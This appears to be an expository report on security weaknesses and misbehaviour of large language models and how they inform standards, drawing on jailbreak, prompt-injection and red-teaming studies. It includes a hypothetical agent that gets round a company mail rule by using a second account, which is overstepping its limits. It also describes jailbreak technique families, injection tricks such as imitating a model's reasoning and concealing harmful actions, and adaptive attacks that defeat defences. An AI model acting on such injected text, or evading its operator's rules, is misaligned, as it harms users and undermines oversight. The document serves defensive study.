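# Security weaknesses and misbehaviour of large language models as grounds for safety standards

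## Weaknesses, misbehaviour and the kinds of rules that answer them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of text from what came before. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. People use such models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on their computers. But outsiders can trick the models, users can use them to cause harm, and the models sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Companies, standards bodies and governments have started to write rules in response, and those rules depend a good deal on which of these failures their writers had in mind.

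### From text predictor to agent

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The surrounding software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the computation again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

Nobody writes out the rules behind the probabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts prepared for governments, explains that training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called weights, whenever the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). So a developer cannot open the program and find the line that governs what it does with salary records. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a document from a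 stranger also all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark off the parts and train the model to rank some above others, but that ranking is learned and can fail.

The first round of training produces a "base model", which will continue harmful text as readily as any other text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. This training also teaches it to refuse some requests. Bengio and colleagues consider human approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour, because models trained on it sometimes flatter their users. Developers also train models against known attacks, but this requires examples of each attack, so new attacks can succeed before developers have trained against them.

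Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters screen its inputs and outputs, but they use some computing power and certain attacks get past them. Operators can also monitor the model's written reasoning, require a person's approval for risky steps, or run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its actions from affecting other systems. People therefore use a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, filters and web access. Engineers combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, which works only to the extent that the safeguards fail for different reasons.

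An agent is a model connected to tools. The model writes commands in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs each command and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of steps. Its errors therefore have effects outside the conversation. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database. They conclude that a weakness belongs to the whole application, including its permissions and data sources, and that studying the weights alone will miss much of it.

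### One leak, three causes

A hypothetical company gives its staff an email assistant that can read a user's mailbox, search shared folders and send messages. The assistant emails a folder of salary records to an address outside the company. Its log shows only a search, an attachment and a sent message, which is consistent with at least three explanations.

In one case, an outsider emailed the user instructions meant for any assistant that might read the message. When the user asked for a summary of the morning's mail, the model followed those instructions. This attack, called prompt injection, exploits a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system break its security rules. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Fixing the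 weakness is mostly a matter of system design. The company can keep outside text from triggering actions, give the assistant access to fewer folders and hold back mail to unfamiliar addresses.

The user may instead be leaving for a competitor and have asked the assistant to do this. In that case the assistant worked as built, and the harm is misuse. Training the model to ignore instructions from strangers would not help, because this instruction came from the person entitled to give it. The company needs the same protection it would need against a dishonest employee with an ordinary mail program, such as tighter permissions on the folder and alerts on bulk transfers. If the model had first refused and the user had then found wording that got round the refusal, the case would involve a vulnerability, in the form of a jailbreak, as well as misuse.

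Suppose a user asks an assistant to settle a payroll query with an outside accountant. A company rule blocks the attachment, so the model uses a second mail account that the rule does not cover, and sends the whole folder when one line would have been enough. This is misbehaviour, meaning harmful or unauthorised action that no operator or attacker instructed. The term implies nothing about intent and covers blunders as well as workarounds. A filter for malicious text would not have caught this, because there was no such text to find. The company has to close the second route, monitor what the agent does as well as what it reads, and be able to stop it quickly. The developer must check whether training rewarded finishing the task by any means.

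To tell these stories apart, an investigator needs the text that the model read before it acted. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) saw a tension between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. In this case, the preserved evidence would include the salary records.

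Researchers define these categories differently. Natanzi and Tang count as a vulnerability any weakness that someone can exploit or that can be "accidentally triggered", which includes some of what this report calls misbehaviour. Li and Fung classify all three causes as security threats. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions. Counts of "security incidents" are therefore hard to compare across these schemes.

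### Target and source

Incident responders use a coarser division. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation to the NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories. AI is the "object" of an incident when someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, for instance through prompt injection, model theft or poisoned training data. AI is the "subject" when its use or failure causes harm while those security properties stay intact. Examples include help with a bioweapon, false statements and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

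MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A of its revised handbook to cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadline for either part. Part B would group misuse with misbehaviour, although their remedies differ. The grouping makes sense for an agency that already has a handbook for cyberattacks and wants to know which incidents fall outside it.

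In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices, with a narrower definition, for organisations that train or test agents. According to an account in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order; it does not imply superhuman ability.) The system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in a cybersecurity incident. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. Actions caused by prompt injection, or by a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off), therefore count as instructed. Of the three salary leaks, only the one involving the accountant could be a control incident.

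In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to the definition's exclusion of injected and backdoored agents, and to practices that address the laboratories instead of the outside organisations their agents reach. The second objection seems stronger. A leak caused by injection still fits the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, but a document written for an agent's owner gives little guidance to other organisations the agent affects.

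Target and source are roles in an event, and one system can play both. In the injection example, the assistant is the target of the stranger's message and then the source of the leak. A model can also be a tool in someone else's attack. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, calls this role "force-multiplier" and notes that defenders can use models this way too.

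### "Safety" and "security"

Engineers outside AI usually distinguish safety from security by the cause of harm. Menon and Vidalis, who study conflicts between the two fields, define safety as protection from accidental failures that result in harm, and security as protection from malicious attack. Bengio and colleagues define safety more widely. They call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and secure if it withstands technical interference such as a cyberattack. The departing employee is a security problem under the first pair of definitions and a safety problem under the second.

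*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues for separating safety from security by cause, but concedes that misuse is hard to place. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) handles misuse better by separating them according to what one is trying to protect. Safety work starts from the bad consequences of a failure, and security work starts from a particular component or property that must hold. If a jailbreak yields only information found in any library, security has failed because the developer's rule was broken, but hardly anyone is less safe. When people disagree about whether jailbreaks matter, often some are asking whether the rule held and others whether anyone is less safe.

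According to the same paper, security is often a precondition for safety, since an attacker who can steer a system can make it do harm. But security does not guarantee safety, because a system that no one has attacked can still cause harm by sending the folder to the accountant.

Some of the confusion between "safety" and "security" predates AI. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, warned that the two words change meaning between engineering disciplines and that this causes problems in risk assessment for critical infrastructure. Spiekermann notes that German, Spanish and Swedish often use a single word for both. Whether a rule that requires "secure AI" covers misbehaviour depends entirely on its definitions.

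### The ladder of rules

Company policy is the least binding kind of rule, because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes unless a contract or a law prevents it. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models.

The next kind of rule is voluntary guidance, such as the October practices. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect these practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. This forecast is plausible, since a party accused of carelessness will have to explain why it ignored published advice.

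A control catalogue is more specific. A control here is a measure that an organisation takes to reduce a risk, whereas in "control incident" the word refers to human command over the agent. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a long catalogue of such measures. Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security* describes one recent addition, which sets electronic formats for recording security events. An organisation selects the controls that suit its risks. A technical standard goes further and states the requirements that a product or organisation must meet before it can claim to conform. It becomes binding only when a law or contract adopts it.

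US defence contracting shows how that adoption works. In May 2026, NIST finished revising SP 800-172, a set of enhanced controls for protecting sensitive government information. Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* explains that the revision does not immediately apply to contractors. The Department of War still requires those seeking its highest certification level to implement 24 controls from the February 2021 version. The revision added 80 controls, which cannot enter the programme without further rulemaking. Binding requirements can therefore lag years behind NIST's guidance, which matters for a technology that changes as fast as large language models.

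Statutes give rules their legal force but seldom contain the technical detail, which comes from lower-level documents. An older edition of NIST's incident-response handbook describes this arrangement for US federal agencies. A 2002 law requires them to have procedures for detecting, reporting and responding to security incidents, a mandatory 2006 standard sets minimum requirements, and the control catalogue contains the specifics. The European Union's AI Act is also a statute, but Bengio and colleagues find that most management of AI risk remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legally required.

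### From an observation to a compliance test

The reasoning behind an evidence-based rule links an observation, a class of failure, a judgement of risk, a control and a test of compliance. For example, researchers might observe that emails containing injected instructions make an AI assistant forward files in 2 per cent of attempts, and classify the failure as prompt injection. Someone must then judge the risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

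The probability that an attack succeeds in use depends on both the 2 per cent success rate measured in the laboratory and the number of hostile emails the assistant receives. If 50 arrive each month, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If only one arrives in a year, the same laboratory result implies a 2 per cent chance for the whole year. Severity needs separate evidence, because whether the assistant leaks a lunch menu or a payroll, the test records both as the same result.

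A control chosen for the wrong class of failure can work as designed and still prevent nothing. Suppose the company requires users to approve every attachment before it is sent. An attentive user would stop the injected leak and probably the one to the accountant, but the departing employee would approve the request.

Finally, someone has to check that organisations follow the rules. NIST publishes assessment procedures alongside its enhanced controls, and Ross and Pillitteri (2025) drafted the latest set in *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*. For the approval rule, an assessor could inspect the settings and try to send a file from a test account. This would show that the request for approval appears, but not that anyone reads it, so a company whose staff approve every request within a second could pass. Bengio and colleagues warn of "automation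 bias", people's tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves. Some of the enhanced controls also let each organisation set its own values, such as a time period, so two companies can meet the same requirement with protections of quite different strength.

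## Jailbreaks that make a model break its developer's rules

A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to make it do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection it is an outsider.

### Why refusal can fail

A model learns to refuse from examples, and it may not refuse requests that look different from them. *Security Stress Test*, by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, describes an extreme case in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a Chinese developer. The model blocked every plainly worded request for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but low-skill attackers using jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged.

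Developers train models both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims conflict. Most people who ask about poisons or malware have ordinary reasons, and a model that refused to discuss these subjects would be of little use to a toxicologist or a network administrator. The model has to judge a user's purpose from the text alone, and users can lie about it. The test prompts in *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) exploited this weakness by leaving out the harmful aim, claiming professional authority or presenting the request as fiction. When a short label described the answer as fictional or educational, some models answered requests that they otherwise blocked.

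Safety training also covers some languages and formats better than others. A model may refuse a request in ordinary English but answer it in a rare language or a simple cipher, because its safety training included few such examples. Greater ability does not close this gap. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, an attacker may be able to converse with a capable model in an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it cannot read.

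*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sorts 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public papers, code and forums, into four families. Twenty-three can carry the harmful request, for instance as role-play or as a document for the model to complete. Another 21 support the request with a persona, a false claim of authority or invented earlier messages in which the model seems to have complied already. Seventeen change the request's form through encoding, translation or pictures of text, and six are follow-up messages that press for more after a first answer. Attackers can combine the techniques into more than 100 million variants. Blocking one prompt that has circulated online achieves little, because an attacker can reword the same idea.

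Timm and colleagues left out "dynamic" attacks, in which software repeatedly revises its attempt based on the model's responses. These attacks are powerful but often cost more and take more skill to set up.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number made, but they define "success" and "attempt" differently. A success may be any answer to a harmful request, or only an answer that would really help a criminal. An attempt may be a single prompt, or ten tries at the same harmful request that count as one success if any of them works. Grouping tries this way gives a higher rate for the same model.

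If the tries are independent, it is easy to convert one into the other. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance passes 50 per cent at 69 attempts and 99 per cent at 459. A model that resists 99 attacks in 100 is therefore poor protection against anyone who can automate attempts with a script.

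Real tries are not independent, so assuming that they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. If one of 100 phrasings of a request always works against a model and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1 per cent. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen phrasing 100 times has a 1 per cent chance of success, but one who sends each phrasing once is certain to succeed.

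Attackers also learn from failed attempts. In *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 models by the security vendor Cisco, 2.19 per cent of single-message attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 11.16 per cent of attacks spread over several messages. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74 and 24.68 per cent. Against three Amazon models, however, the attacks spread over several messages succeeded less often. The formula also assumes that the attacker gets all k tries, but a provider can ban an account after a few suspicious ones.

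### Comparing models

Akiri and colleagues compared nine model deployments in 2025, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of DeepSeek V3. They sent each one the same single-message prompts in 24 categories of harm, and human reviewers judged whether each answer crossed the harm threshold for its category. None of the nine refused a violent-crime request presented as fiction, but GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout outright refused a request about selling drugs that was also labelled as fiction.

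The team had revised its prompts until they worked on DeepSeek V3, and 91 per cent of the final set did. This makes DeepSeek look worse than a neutral set of prompts would. For the other models, the results show how well attacks developed on DeepSeek transfer, and attacks tailored to those models might succeed much more often.

Akiri and colleagues combine the share of harmful answers, D, and the share of refusals, R, in a Risk Severity Index, (1 + D − R) / 2, where lower means safer. Very different models can get the same score. A model that answers every prompt with harmless generalities (D = 0, R = 0) scores 0.5, and so does a model that refuses half the prompts and gives harmful answers to the rest (D = 0.5, R = 0.5).

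Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026), in *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, tested five models, most of them already old, with 2,000 prompts each. They had collected jailbreaks from forums, code repositories and social media and written variants of the ones that worked. The last column below is 100 minus the sum of their two published rates.

| Model | Attack succeeded (%) | Model refused (%) | Neither (%) |
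|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 11.9 | 56.2 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.5 | 60.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4 | 55.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8 | 43.0 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.8 | 44.5 | 25.7 |

Chance alone could explain the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4, but not the gap between the top and bottom rows. Onitiju and Vakilinia do not say who or what judged whether an attack had succeeded, so all five rates are hard to interpret. They suggest that LLaMA's openness to public scrutiny may have made it safer. One model is weak evidence for this, and LLaMA may often have been unable to give a useful harmful answer, since nearly a third of its answers were neither refusals nor successes.

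Some of their results for particular kinds of attack seem to rest on very few prompts. They report a 100 per cent failure rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo against "privilege escalation", meaning attempts to override or extract the model's standing instructions, and they advise organisations to avoid the model for sensitive uses. But all five models' rates in that category are multiples of 25 per cent, as they would be if each model were tested on only four prompts.

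AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 its testers had found one in every system they had tested, though the effort needed varied widely. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, to more than seven hours, using a new attack. Protection was weaker for other harmful content, for which AISI's Xander Davies gave a typical time of 10 minutes, compared with five hours for biological misuse (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much work companies put into their defences.

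The number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak can overstate how well a model is protected, because someone has to find the jailbreak only once, and anyone who gets a copy can use it until the developer blocks it.

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of their techniques on each of four leading models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of five domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 against xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of 500 combinations that experts put together, 385 worked against Grok, 231 against Gemini, and none against the other two. *Introducing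 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for those two would cost at least $14,000, if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists.

The combinations were drawn at random, so the repeated-attempt formula fits fairly well. If 0.3 per cent of all combinations worked against Claude Fable 5, a sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The test therefore cannot comfortably exclude a rate slightly below 0.3 per cent, which would mean almost 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million.

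US government evaluations have focused on how American and Chinese models differ. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* says that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the companies' services. This is almost certainly not true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so some of the American models may have been protected by company filters that the DeepSeek models lacked.

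Filters probably don't account for the whole gap, but nationality is a poor explanation too. Both of the models that FAR.AI broke cheaply are American. On the jailbreak tests in *aiXamine* (2026), two Qwen3.5 models from China's Alibaba scored above 99 out of 100 for resistance, ahead of Claude 4.5 at 98 and GPT-5 at 90, while DeepSeek-R1, also Chinese, scored 52. Google's Gemini 3 scored about 95 on each of two sets of fixed attacks but 20 on a set that adapts to the model's answers.

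*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits. The assessment does not compare these safeguards with those of the closed American models, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do.

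### Screening inputs and outputs

The filters around a model are usually classifiers, smaller models that sort text into harmful and harmless. An input classifier reads the user's message before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Each gives the text a score, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Output classifiers help against disguised requests because a useful answer has to contain the harmful material in some form. However, an attacker may get the model to disguise the answer as well.

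AISI links the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours to extra layers of this kind, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, along with better safety training and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Each layer often covers only one subject; a classifier for biological weapons, for example, does not screen for fraud. AISI notes that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to screen without blocking honest users.

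Lowering the threshold at which a filter blocks prompts catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Onitiju and Vakilinia built an input filter that caught 83 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 400 harmless prompts. The false alarm rate was 2 per cent for programming requests and 12 per cent for role-playing games. They tuned the filter on prompts from their own collection, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new attacks. The filter added 15.4 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, compared with typical response times of half a second to two seconds.

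A 5 per cent false-positive rate is too high when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, then among 100,000 prompts the filter stops 83 of the 100 attacks and blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, or 60 for every attack it stops. A service with many users needs a far lower false-positive rate, or a second check on the prompts the filter flags.

Published tests often measure how many attacks a filter blocks but not how many harmless requests it refuses. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) ran 100 adversarial prompts through five versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers. Detection ranged from 7 to 76 per cent, and the version that detected the most was also the smallest and fastest, at 0.165 seconds per prompt. Since the set contained no harmless prompts, a filter that blocked everything would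 have scored 100 per cent. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart and scores wrongful refusals separately.

Two filters that each miss 17 per cent of attacks would together miss about 3 per cent if their errors were independent, but a disguised prompt that gets past one may well get past the other. Layered protections also failed in tests when prompts targeted each filter in sequence, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of an update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

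In 2026 the best classifiers have made universal jailbreaks hard to produce without eliminating them. FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that these models resist the low-effort, fixed attacks it used. But in February AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues excluded this and other dynamic methods. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan found in December that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

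### When the user holds the weights

All of these defences assume that the developer runs the system. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer, with no outside filter unless they install one. They can also remove the model's tendency to refuse with a modest amount of further training, since it learned to refuse through training. Akiri and colleagues cite work in which researchers largely undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. The developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

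Qwen3.5's high scores apply only to the model as Alibaba released it. If a company hosts it and customers can only send messages, the model's refusals still protect against misuse by those customers, but they offer little protection against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain material from its training data. AISI sees early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method will be. Removing knowledge after training looks less promising because limited further training can often restore it, according to Help Net Security.

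Some open-weight models need little modification to help with hacking. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3, which China's Z.AI released in August 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it tested, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, reported that fairly simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards.

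AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable closed models are still worthwhile because they delay dangerous abilities becoming cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. That delay may be short, since NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems in cybersecurity.

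## Prompt injection, when a model obeys outside text

Prompt injection reaches a model through material it reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The user is often the victim and may never learn of the attack. Researchers also call it "agent hijacking" when the model is an agent.

### How outside text becomes a command

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The assistant fetches the inbox, which adds the messages to its input tokens. One message, a marketing email from an attacker, contains instructions to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of the summary.

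That sequence now holds the attacker's text alongside the developer's rules and the user's request. If the attacker's text influences the model's prediction enough, the model writes a command to mark the deadline message as read. The command is well formed and the assistant has permission to manage the mailbox, so the software carries it out. The user reads an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The attacker needs no password because the assistant acts with the user's permissions.

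Most agent software keeps a record of such commands, but the records are long and few users would search them. Dziemian and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

Injected text can look harmless. In one set of tests, the most successful strategy was to imitate the model's own reasoning, so that the model continued from a conclusion the attacker had written. Other attackers present the action they want as a routine step that the user's task requires.

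### Why the SQL comparison misleads

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as Li and Fung do. SQL injection is an older attack on websites that build database commands by joining their own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types SQL, the language of database commands, can get the database to run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with gaps and supply the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database never interprets that text as a command.

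David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. Marking outside text and training the model to give it lower priority only add a distinction on top of a technology that lacks one. Blocking known phrases is an even weaker defence, as it is against jailbreaks.

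David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead, an established term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so engineers can only make attacks rarer and less harmful. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that job. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build AI into their products.

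The two attacks also differ in whether users ever want the system to follow outside text. A website loses nothing by treating a customer's surname purely as data, because a surname should never be a database command. But people often want an agent to follow outside text, such as a manual's instructions for installing a program. Even a model that could perfectly separate the user's words from everyone else's would have to work out which outside instructions the user wanted it to follow.

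### Tests and competitions

A low success rate for attacks may mean only that the testers used old ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich in which each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks on this model, and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking simulations, although the testers had not designed them for those settings.

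CAISI also repeated attacks on five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent for one attempt and 80 per cent over 25 attempts. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate over 25 attempts would be almost 100 per cent. The actual rate was lower because the agent resisted some of the tasks fairly consistently. The average also gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom.

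Public competitions produce many more attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held on Gray Swan's platform in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings. Some 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 per cent. By the repeated-attempt formula, an attacker with that success rate would have an even chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and a 97 per cent chance in 100.

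Real attackers can do better by reusing attacks that have already worked. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the competition's attacks and ran them against 19 models. One attempt per target behaviour produced 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models.

The figure of 3.4 per cent also combines injections with direct attacks, in which the competitor played the agent's user. Counted per session instead of per attempt, direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and injections 27.1 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent. Developers have worked hard to teach models to refuse harmful requests from users, and this training seems to help less when the request arrives in a document.

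Gray Swan's next competition, held in late 2025, allowed only prompt injections. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors found a working attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37.

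Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The competitors could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which command to trigger, and the organisers had asked vendors to turn off outside filters. In other respects the rates understate that vulnerability, because they include failed experiments by beginners and exclude attacks that worked but left a trace in the agent's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those, but concealment may not matter to a thief who needs only one payment to go through.

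Attacks that beat the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked most often on other models. The 44 attacks in this group succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others, while none of the successful attacks collected from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models after small changes in wording. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit general weaknesses in how models learn to follow instructions. More capable models were slightly more resistant on average, but with only 13 models that could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

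### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many published defences had looked excellent because their developers tested them only on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them, some meant to stop injections and some to stop jailbreaks. Their software repeatedly wrote a piece of text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

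Most of the defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but most now failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of them mark trusted text or repeat the user's request after the outside material. Old attacks beat these as little as 1 per cent of the time, and the new ones more than 95 per cent. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Of four filters that look for injected text, three failed more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent.

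Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model issues the same commands again, they probably came from the outside text, and MELON raises an alarm. The automated attack got past MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how it works and 95 per cent of the time with that information, by finding text that made the model behave differently in the two runs.

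These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the software that attacked the filters received each filter's confidence score, which a real product could keep secret. The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. All the injection defences they tested try to prevent or detect the deception, and none restricts what an agent can do once an attack has worked.

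### Rates for newer models

Developers have started to publish success rates for repeated injection attempts. Anthropic's figures for four versions of its Claude Opus model appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat article, and security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column below gives the rate that the repeated-attempt formula predicts if attempts are independent.

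| Model and test | One attempt (%) | Several attempts (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, selected strong attacks | 4.7 | 63 after 100 | 99 |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8 | 78.6 after 200 | over 99.9 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 0.5 | 5.5 after 15 | 7.2 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 0.2 | 2.0 after 15 | 3.0 |

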